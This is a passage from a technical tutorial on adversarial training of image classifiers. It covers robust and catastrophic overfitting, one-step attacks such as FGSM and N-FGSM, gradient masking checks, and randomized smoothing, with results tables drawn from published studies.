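Distillation replaces the one-hot label with the predictions of another network, the teacher. Lee and Chung found that a robust teacher can be a bad one. They compared two teachers by the entropy of their predictions on the unlearnable images, which ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for ten equally likely classes:

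| Teacher's entropy | Student's final AutoAttack accuracy | Drop from peak under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 1.882 | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

The figures are averages over five distillation methods. The confident teacher was itself very robust, with 66.1% AutoAttack accuracy in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It could use features that the smaller student could not represent, so the student had to memorize noise to match the teacher's confidence.

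Lee and Chung suggest a way to screen teachers before distillation. A team trains one network with PGD up to its most robust epoch, collects the training images that network gets wrong, and picks a teacher with high entropy on attacked versions of those images. When Lee and Chung distilled a network from an earlier copy of itself, the copy from the best epoch reduced overfitting, but the copy from the last epoch made it worse.

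### Recombining recent updates

*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* uses held-out images to set how much of each recent update to keep. The method records the change in the weights over four stretches of 400 batches, multiplies each change by a factor between 0 and 1, and sets the factors to minimize the loss on attacked held-out images. The stronger version has separate factors for each block of layers.

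Here are the remedies' CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. Accuracy isn't comparable between different networks:

| Training | Network | Best | Final | Tests by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 47.7% | 41.8% | Dong and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | ResNet-18 | 49.0% | 44.4% | Dong and colleagues |
| Temporal ensembling | ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 49.6% | Dong and colleagues |
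| Distillation and weight averaging | ResNet-18 | 50.4% | 49.8% | Dong and colleagues |
| MLCAT weight perturbation | ResNet-18 | 50.7% | 50.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| Recombined updates | WRN-34-10 | 52.2% | 53.9% | *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* |
| TRADES with weight averaging | WRN-28-10 | 54.6% | 44.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same with 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 63.7% | 63.8% | Wang and colleagues |

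### Training on generated images

The largest gain in the table comes from more data. Wang and colleagues produced extra CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had itself seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. They varied the number of generated images in 400-epoch runs:

| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
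| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

As the number of images increases, the peak moves steadily later, reaching the end of the run at about 500,000 images. Beyond that, more images add little for this network and training length. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. A larger network, WRN-70-16, reached 70.7% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs.

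Image quality matters as well. With one million images from only five generation steps, accuracy was 57.8%. With 20 steps, it was 63.4%.

An epoch always contained 50,000 images in total, so generated images didn't make it longer. In the runs with 20 million generated images, each epoch used 10,000 real images and 40,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, the network therefore saw each generated image 0.8 times on average and each real one 80 times. Such a run ends too early, which Wang and colleagues call robust underfitting. Longer runs did better:

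| Epochs | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 370 | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| 800 | 755 | 65.7% | 65.6% |
| 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 2,000 | 1,978 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Without generated images, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs moved the best epoch only from 86 to 88, even though it stretched the learning-rate schedule. This suggests that the number of passes over the data mattered more than the schedule. But repeating the real images can't be the whole cause of overfitting, since the 2,400-epoch run used each of them about 480 times without a decline.

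These results fit the memorization account better than the stability bound. The bound includes a term that grows with training time regardless of the amount of data, but robustness did not meaningfully decline even after 2,400 epochs. Xiao and colleagues' 2024 paper treats robust overfitting and the shortage of data as separate problems, but here more data solved both.

More recent work adds two qualifications. The confident teacher in Lee and Chung's comparison had trained on 100 million generated images, so a model that benefits from such data isn't necessarily a good source of labels for a smaller one. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* notes that using generated images takes a lot of computation and suggests choosing them by the features that classes share, but does not test the idea.

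### How the remedies change the stopping rule

If the team plans to keep the weight-averaged model, it should run the validation attack on that model. The averaged weights lag behind the weights being trained, so the averaged model's accuracy may peak slightly later.

Softer labels raise the lowest training loss a network can reach. If label smoothing spreads 10% of the probability evenly over ten classes, the loss can't fall below 0.50 even with a perfect fit. Weight perturbation also raises the training loss, because it measures the loss at deliberately worse weights. In both cases, a loss threshold from an ordinary run no longer applies, but robust accuracy on held-out images still works as a stopping criterion. Temporal ensembling also needs a patience setting long enough for its penalty to take effect before the run ends.

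The method fits its factors to the held-out images when it recombines updates, so the team needs another held-out set to choose a checkpoint.

With enough generated data, a best checkpoint near the end of a run suggests that a longer run might do better. Wang and colleagues lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, so training longer means restarting with a longer schedule. In their results, going from 1,200 to 1,600 epochs added 0.5 points to final accuracy, and each further 400 epochs added about 0.1. Five repeats of a similar run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, about the size of those later gains, so there was little reason to go beyond 1,600 epochs.

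Saving the best checkpoint is still worthwhile with any of these remedies. In Wang and colleagues' runs with 20 million generated images, choosing it over the last checkpoint lost at most 0.3 points. In their 400-epoch run without generated images, the same choice gained 9.7 points.

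## Detecting a model that has learned only the training attack

Extra images can prevent robust overfitting, but they don't help a model that has adapted to the training attack. Such a model can do well on both training images and new ones under that attack, yet misclassify almost all of them under a stronger one.

### Overfitting to images and overfitting to an attack

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden failure of networks trained on one-step attacks: accuracy under PGD drops to about zero, often within an epoch. Robust overfitting, despite the similar name, comes from fitting the training images too closely. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define the catastrophic kind by comparing a weak training attack with a stronger one:

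| Measurement | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, training attack | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy jumps |
| Training images, stronger attack | Accuracy usually keeps rising | Accuracy collapses |
| New images, training attack | Accuracy falls slowly | Accuracy jumps |
| New images, stronger attack | Accuracy falls slowly | Accuracy collapses |

Testing on held-out images can detect catastrophic overfitting only if the validation attack is stronger than the training attack. The collapse also affects the training images, so Wong and colleagues could detect it by running PGD on one small batch of them.

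Networks lose features shared between classes in both failures, but they lose far more in catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports a similarity score that was still 9.0 at the end of PGD training but only 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

### How a one-step attack stops working

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image and then moves by the whole budget. This works well if the loss is nearly linear, so that it keeps rising along the way. Training can remove that condition:

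1. Early on, the loss is close to linear, and FGSM and PGD fool about the same number of images.
2. FGSM always moves the same distance, so training lowers the loss mainly at that distance. The network can achieve this by bending the loss surface.
3. The loss now rises near the image and falls again further out. A full FGSM step jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low.
4. PGD takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each, so it still finds the peak.
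5. FGSM no longer produces examples that fool the network, so further training does nothing to repair the weakness.

Suppose that using a fraction t of the budget changes the loss by:

```
4t − 5t²
```

The slope at the original image is 4, so a linear estimate predicts that a full step will raise the loss by 4, but the full step lowers it by 1. The loss peaks at t = 0.4, where it is 0.8 higher than at the start. PGD with steps of 0.25 would move to t = 0.25, then to t = 0.5, and then back and forth between them, staying close to the peak.

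Real networks show the same pattern. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM fooled their collapsed network most often when they shortened its step to about 20% of the usual length. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues trained a network at 8/255, and its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the image's content.

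Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed one collapse batch by batch, with 196 batches per epoch. The network was robust for the first 140 batches. By batch 392, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was zero, and FGSM steps of every length they tried had become nearly harmless. The gradients grew quickly and the short FGSM steps became effective only after that, as a new decision boundary formed around the attacked images.

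The training loss barely changes when a model overfits to the training attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* measures loss and accuracy along a straight line from a network's averaged weights, which were still robust, to its collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. Because training works by lowering this loss, it does little to move the weights back.

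The same failure occurs in large modern networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with FGSM from random starting points and a budget of 4/255. Robustness collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57, accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

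### Large gradients and the size of the step

Some images are more likely to trigger the collapse than others. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their input gradients during a healthy run. They then trained new networks on only the 20% to 40% of images with the smallest gradients or the 20% to 40% with the largest, using the same number of updates for each. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, no network collapsed. As they increased the step, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

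When the gradient is large, a small change to the image can change the loss a lot, so one long step is more likely to miss the peak. Huang and colleagues therefore give images with large gradients shorter steps and the others longer ones. In their test on a wide network, this prevented a collapse even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 it replaced.

Adapting the step length to each image doesn't always stop a network from learning only the training attack. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on a single step of DeepFool, which chooses its own length for every image. Accuracy under ten-step PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. In this run, long steps still did more damage than short ones, but DeepFool's steps had become too short to fool the network.

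Teymourian and colleagues' 2026 method, SORA, uses the bend in the loss to set the step. The ratio of the slope after a step to the slope before it shows how quickly the loss is levelling off. In the example above, a trial step of 0.1 lowers the slope from 4 to 3, a ratio of 0.75. Dividing the trial step by one minus the ratio gives 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, exactly where the peak is. SORA replaces the trial step in this formula with a constant and uses a running average v of the ratio:

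```
longest step = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )        (2ε if v is 1 or more)
```

SORA then gives each pixel value a random step between zero and this length, so the network can't adapt to a single distance. Both slopes come from gradients that one-step training already computes, and SORA applies the result to the next batch, so it adds negligible computation.

SORA used the longest permitted step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, but kept adjusting the step on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Its accuracy on PathMNIST under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 0.4% for plain FGSM training and 1.9% for N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the step-size rule, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. SORA's advantage was much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.6%, compared with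 17.2% for a competing method, AAER.

### DeepFool's fine-tuning experiment

A network can also learn the wrong thing from perturbations that are too large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took four trained networks and fine-tuned each for five more epochs at half the learning rate, using only perturbed training images. They trained one version of each network on DeepFool examples and another on FGSM examples. For comparison, they also ran five extra epochs on clean images.

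Measured with DeepFool, average robustness rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for the NIN network on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on DeepFool examples. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it. The test errors on clean images also differed:

| Network and data | Clean images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
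| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blame the size of the FGSM perturbations, which were several times larger than necessary. A large enough change can turn a handwritten 1 into something that looks like a 7, while the label is still 1. To test this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before fine-tuning. The larger perturbations made the network less robust, although their directions had not changed.

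Perturbation size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shaeiri and colleagues used perturbations about as large as the FGSM ones in ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, and the resulting model was still accurate and robust. They updated the perturbations as the network changed, whereas the fine-tuning reused the same perturbed images for all five epochs. The gains from DeepFool examples were also not tested with a different attack, and Yan and colleagues later saw average robustness fall when they fine-tuned on a fixed set of DeepFool examples.

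The experiment also shows how measuring robustness with the training attack can lead to a poor stopping decision. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned NIN on FGSM examples again with a 90% lower learning rate and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM overstated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected in the first extra epoch.

### How gradient masking inflates distances

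Gradient masking affects minimum-norm attacks because they use gradients to choose the direction and length of their steps. DeepFool calculates its step length by dividing the gap between class scores by the size of the gradient. Suppose the gap is 1 and the nearest boundary is 0.1 away, but masking has reduced the size of the gradient at the image to 0.5. DeepFool's first step then has length 1/0.5 = 2. If the label changes there, DeepFool stops and reports a distance about 20 times too large. A rule that ends training when the measured distance reaches 0.5 would count this image as robust, although a perturbation of 0.1 changes its label.

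A search over budgets can also miss an attack that works if, to save time, it tries a large budget first and tests smaller ones only when the attack succeeds. This shortcut is safe only if an attack that fails with a large budget also fails with a small one. On a network like the one Teymourian and colleagues tested, an FGSM search could fail on an image at 6/255, move on to larger budgets and never try 2/255, where the attack would have worked.

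Some distance measurements can reveal catastrophic overfitting. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli ran DeepFool for up to 50 steps, the average distance to the decision boundary fell suddenly at the collapse, and the attack needed more steps to reach the boundary. Under a stopping rule based on this distance, the collapse would not have looked like progress.

### Signs that the attack is failing

These signs are easier to judge by comparison with a healthy model. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a second Swin Transformer on clean images only, with a penalty on large input gradients. Because attacks rely on those gradients, the researchers had to check that the penalty hadn't merely made adversarial examples harder to find. The network passed this check, and its results appear below.

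- One-step attacks fool more images than multi-step attacks with the same budget. If the multi-step attack has enough steps to use its budget, its gradients are probably misleading it.
- Accuracy under FGSM is far above accuracy under PGD, or even above clean accuracy. The network has probably adapted to the one-step attack. A moderate gap isn't enough evidence, since gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.
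- Robustness disappears when the attack gets more steps or restarts. The original attack was too weak to measure it. In one collapsing network, accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD while ten-step PGD fooled nearly every image. For the healthy Swin network, doubling most of AutoAttack's iterations from 100 to 200 lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points.
- Transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on another network, beat white-box attacks. Access to the model should help an attacker, so this suggests that its gradients are misleading. The healthy network had 63.6% accuracy under a transfer attack and 54% under the same attack run on its own gradients.
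- Accuracy stays well above zero at a huge budget. The attack is failing, because an unrestricted attacker could replace the image altogether. The healthy network's accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew to 32/255. This check needs a multi-step attack, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM can fail on some images at any budget, even when the network has no defence.

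Passing these checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack. The healthy network's accuracy was still about two percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

### Checks for every epoch and what to do on an alarm

After every epoch, a team should measure clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy and ten-step PGD accuracy on the same held-out images. Restarts, transfer attacks and very large budgets take longer, so the team can save them for checkpoints that are serious candidates for the final model.

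One-step training also allows a check on every batch with almost no extra computation. PertAlign, from Teymourian and colleagues, measures how similar the input gradient's direction is before and after the attack step. It stays high while the loss is nearly linear and falls as the loss becomes more curved. In one run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

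For the check after each epoch, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* sets the alarm at a drop of more than 8 points below the best PGD accuracy so far. Accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best over 600 healthy epochs, and it fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse, which leaves a narrow margin for the threshold. One run recovered and finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when the threshold was 8 points, but finished at 7.9% when a threshold of 10 delayed the alarm by an epoch. These numbers come from one training method, so a team using a different method should measure the normal variation in its own runs.

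A slow decline from robust overfitting can also exceed 8 points, so the response should depend on the training images:

```
after every epoch:
    p ← PGD accuracy on the same held-out images
    if p > best:  best ← p, save this checkpoint
    if best − p > 8 points:
        run PGD on a batch of training images
        if accuracy has collapsed there too:
            return to a checkpoint from before the drop
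            change the training attack and continue
        otherwise:
            handle it as robust overfitting
```

Going back to an earlier checkpoint is only a partial rescue if training then ends. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No random start | 85.2% | 0.0% |
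| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 70.9% | 40.4% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |

Stopping early preserved some robustness but left both networks undertrained. The shorter step prevented the collapse, so the run could finish, and it gave better results on both measures.

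Continuing with the same attack after a collapse makes another collapse likely. In the weight-drift experiments, one version of the alarm reset the network to its averaged weights whenever PGD accuracy dropped too far. With plain FGSM training and no limit on resets, this version reset the network 68 times in 100 epochs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to PGD training when a collapse appears. Later collapses became much rarer, so the extra PGD training added little to the total computation. Shorter or adaptive steps are alternatives that take less computation.

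Smoothing the loss surface is a less reliable fix if the attack stays weak. A loss function tested by You and Lee does this by limiting how much an attack can change the network's scores. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack for most one-step methods but lowered it from 43.3% to 38.5% for FGSM with a random start. They suspect the attack's poor examples led the network to smooth the wrong regions.

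Even a good check can miss a collapse. One network in the weight-drift experiments kept 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images, and its gradient directions looked normal. On the test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. The only visible sign of a problem was its clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with about 80% in the healthy runs. An unexplained jump in clean accuracy is therefore a good reason to run a stronger attack on fresh images before accepting a checkpoint.

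## Adding random noise to training data and attacks

The one-step run that stayed robust to the end in Wong and colleagues' comparison started its attack from a random point. Noise can also enter training and prediction in other ways, for different reasons:

| Where the noise goes | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | The model trains on noisy copies, without any attack | A smoother model at almost no cost |
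| Start of the attack | The attack begins at a random point within the budget | More varied adversarial examples |
| Before a one-step attack | Noise larger than the budget moves the image, then the attack takes its step | Preventing catastrophic overfitting |
| Prediction | The finished model adds noise to each input | Disrupting attacks, or proving a safe distance |

### Why large random noise does little harm

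Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel value, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. That is eleven times the common adversarial budget of 0.5, but the noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

Suppose the nearest decision boundary is flat and 0.5 away, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The noise crosses the boundary only if its component toward the boundary exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 puts the whole change in that direction and reaches the boundary every time.

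Real networks have several curved boundaries, so noise causes errors more often than this. But accuracy on noisy images still poorly predicts accuracy under attack, and a rule that stops training once the model withstands random noise would stop far too early.

### Training on noisy copies

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed Gaussian noise as a defence in its own right. They minimized the average loss over noisy versions of each image:

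```
min_θ  E_(x,y)~D  E_(r ~ N(0, σ²))  [ L(θ, x + r, y) ]
```

They made ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a model in only a few directions around each image, while noise covers many. Gaussian noise should also teach the model to become gradually less confident as inputs move away from a training image. Generating the noise takes almost no computation compared with running an attack.

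To measure robustness, they increased an FGSM perturbation in small steps until the label changed. By this measure, noise training more than doubled the relative distance, while adversarial training with FGSM raised it only from 0.202 to 0.226. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their usual ℓ2 attack on it without any changes. The attack succeeded on every image:

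| Measurement | Undefended | Noise-trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance under FGSM | 0.202 | 0.440 | 118% |
| ℓ2 distance under Carlini–Wagner, MNIST | 2.04 | 2.66 | 30% |
| ℓ2 distance under Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 18% |

The measurements also differ in that Carlini and Wagner aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label. Even so, a team that tracked only the FGSM distance would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the noise.

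In both Carlini–Wagner rows, the distance grew by about two standard deviations of the training noise (0.62 for σ = 0.3 and 0.10 for σ = 0.05). This may be a coincidence, but it is roughly what the flat-boundary example would suggest. Noise rarely moves an input further than that in any one direction, so training on it does little to push the boundary further out.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found similar results in *Make Some Noise*. Training networks on uniform noise alone improved accuracy under PGD at small ℓ∞ budgets but was no longer very effective at larger ones. Noisy copies take little compute to add to adversarial training, but they are a poor replacement for it.

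### Starting the attack at a random point

The loss surface can have small bumps around a training image, and a gradient measured there may point the wrong way. PGD's random start moves the attack away from these bumps. It also gives the model different adversarial examples of the same image in different epochs.

One-step attacks need this variety more. As Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, point out, plain FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so it only ever reaches the corners of the allowed region. The version with a random start, known as RS-FGSM, works like this:

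```
η ← uniform random values between −ε and ε
δ ← η + α · sign( ∇_x L(θ, x + η, y) )        # usually α = 1.25 ε
δ ← clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε
```

An older variant, R+FGSM, uses part of the perturbation budget for a random step to a corner of a smaller region and the rest for a gradient step. Training with it gave little robustness to multi-step attacks.

RS-FGSM does better but is fragile. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with RS-FGSM at a budget of 8/255 reached 46.1% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. At 10/255, the network's accuracy was zero. A wider network collapsed even at 8/255.

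### Noise before a one-step attack

Clipping limits how much noise RS-FGSM can use. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and the noise has raised a pixel by 16. An FGSM step of 8 leaves the pixel either 24 or 8 levels above its original value, and clipping reduces the 24 to 8. The pixel ends up the same whichever direction the gradient gives, so the model trains on something closer to pure noise.

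N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues, treats the noise as a change to the training image instead of part of the attack. It draws the noise from a range larger than ε, takes one step and does not clip the result back to the budget:

```
η ← uniform random values between −k and k        # default k = 2ε
x' ← x + η
x_train ← x' + α · sign( ∇_x L(θ, x', y) )        # default α = ε
```

With the default settings, a pixel value can end up 3ε from its original. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each network tested at the budget used in its training:

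| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 56.3% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.7% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM takes no more computation than FGSM. It matched or beat GradAlign, a method that penalizes curvature in the loss directly and takes three times as long. PGD training was more robust than N-FGSM, by 2.3 points at 6/255 and 4.5 points at 16/255, but its attack needs ten gradient steps instead of one. Against AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM's accuracy was 44.4% and plain FGSM's was zero.

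Since N-FGSM makes larger perturbations than the other one-step methods, size alone might explain its success. De Jorge and colleagues tested this by changing the step and the noise separately. Without noise, training collapsed however long they made the step. With noise, these were the accuracies under PGD at 8/255:

| Noise range k | Step of ε | Step of 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 47.9% | 0.0% |
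| ε | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| 2ε | 48.1% | 49.8% |

A longer step helps only if there is enough noise. With k = ε, a step of 1.5ε brought the collapse back. The longer step also reduced clean accuracy, from 80.6% to 76.5% with k = 2ε. The shape of the noise hardly mattered, as Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly the same results.

These findings count against an earlier explanation that the random start helps by shortening perturbations. For an image with d values, the average squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 0.79dε² for RS-FGSM, dε² for FGSM and 2.33dε² for N-FGSM, so the method with the longest perturbations avoids the collapse best. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stayed nearly linear after N-FGSM training, which would keep a single step effective. They did not establish why noise has this effect.

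The defaults don't work everywhere. The ResNet-18 needed k = 3ε on SVHN at 12/255, and a wide network needed k = 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) describe N-FGSM as still prone to catastrophic overfitting at large budgets, where training also needs an explicit penalty.

Schwinn and colleagues had already tried a version without clipping in 2020, with noise up to ε. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the network had 64% accuracy under PGD but 3% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. Noise in the training attack did not prevent gradient masking, so validation for these methods should include a gradient-free attack.

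Training with N-FGSM still requires choosing a checkpoint. On a long training schedule, de Jorge and colleagues saw no sudden collapse, but accuracy under PGD fell from 48.5% at the best checkpoint to 36.6% at the last. A run planned for only 30 epochs ended at 48.1%, 0.4 percentage points below the long run's best checkpoint.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise at prediction time can produce a proof of robustness. Randomized smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyse it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change g's label:

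```
R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
```

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.90 and p_B is 0.05, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73.

With two classes, the formula becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the distance from the image to the boundary if the boundary is flat. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly, a flat boundary is 1.28σ away, and an attacker who moves the image by less than that leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given p_A, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path is the worst case, so any other shape is at least as safe.

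Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the limit is above one half, return the label and σ·Φ⁻¹(limit) as the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The base classifier has to train on noisy images, because heavy noise makes images look so different from clean ones that an ordinary network can't be expected to label them correctly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that combining this with adversarial training gives larger certified radii.

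On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got these results with the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The certificate has several limits:

- It applies to the smoothed classifier. The base network on its own may be easy to fool.
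- It covers ℓ2 changes only. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well beyond most certified radii.
- It guarantees that the label stays the same, even if the label is wrong.
- It can fail for up to 0.1% of images, because it rests on random samples.
- It doesn't stop an attacker from forcing an abstention. A perturbation just inside the radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so that a prediction from a limited number of copies is too uncertain to return.

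*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the certified radius as a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. Unlike a rule based on minimum-norm attacks, a rule based on certified radii can therefore stop training too late but, apart from the small sampling risk, not too early. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds, so 500 validation images would take about two hours per checkpoint, which is reasonable for a few final candidates but not for every epoch.

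### Noise at prediction time without a certificate

Some defences add noise to each input and classify the result, without counting votes or proving robustness. The attacker can't know which noise the model will draw, so a perturbation fitted closely to the noiseless network may fail.

An attacker who knows about the noise can average over it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the method, called expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step, the attack computes the gradient for several noisy copies and follows the mean:

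```
g = (1/m) · Σ_(i=1..m)  ∇_x L(θ, x + δ + η_i, y)
```

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 1 and noise shifts each measurement by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. A single measurement has the right sign 63% of the time, and the mean of ten has the right sign 85% of the time. The mean of 100 almost always has the right sign, so the defender's noise only slows an attacker who averages that many measurements.

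Schwinn and colleagues tested their own noise defence, a layer in front of the network that adds a learned amount of noise to each pixel, against this kind of attack. Measured accuracy under PGD fell as the attack averaged over more draws of the noise, levelling off at about ten draws. They used 100 to be safe. On CIFAR-10, the noise layer raised accuracy under the stronger of two attacks from 50% to 57% but lowered clean accuracy from 77% to 66%.

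Averaging doesn't always reduce the measured benefit. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that AutoAttack's averaging version made no difference to a defence that randomly perturbs its inputs, and notes that EOT is not guaranteed to defeat every kind of randomness. The defence may be robust, or the attack may have failed for another reason. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that noise-injecting defences often owe most of their robustness to obscured gradients, and that a defence can pass the usual five checks and still have this problem.

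If the model draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can also retry the same image. If a perturbed image fools the model on 10% of draws, submitting it 20 times has an 88% chance of fooling the model at least once. Taking a majority vote over many draws, as smoothing does, removes most of this weakness.

### Setting the noise level

For one-step training, N-FGSM's defaults of noise level k = 2ε and step size ε are a good starting point. If PGD accuracy on held-out images collapses, the team can raise k to 3ε or 4ε, or shorten the step. De Jorge and colleagues found that increasing the noise reduces clean accuracy less than lengthening the step does.

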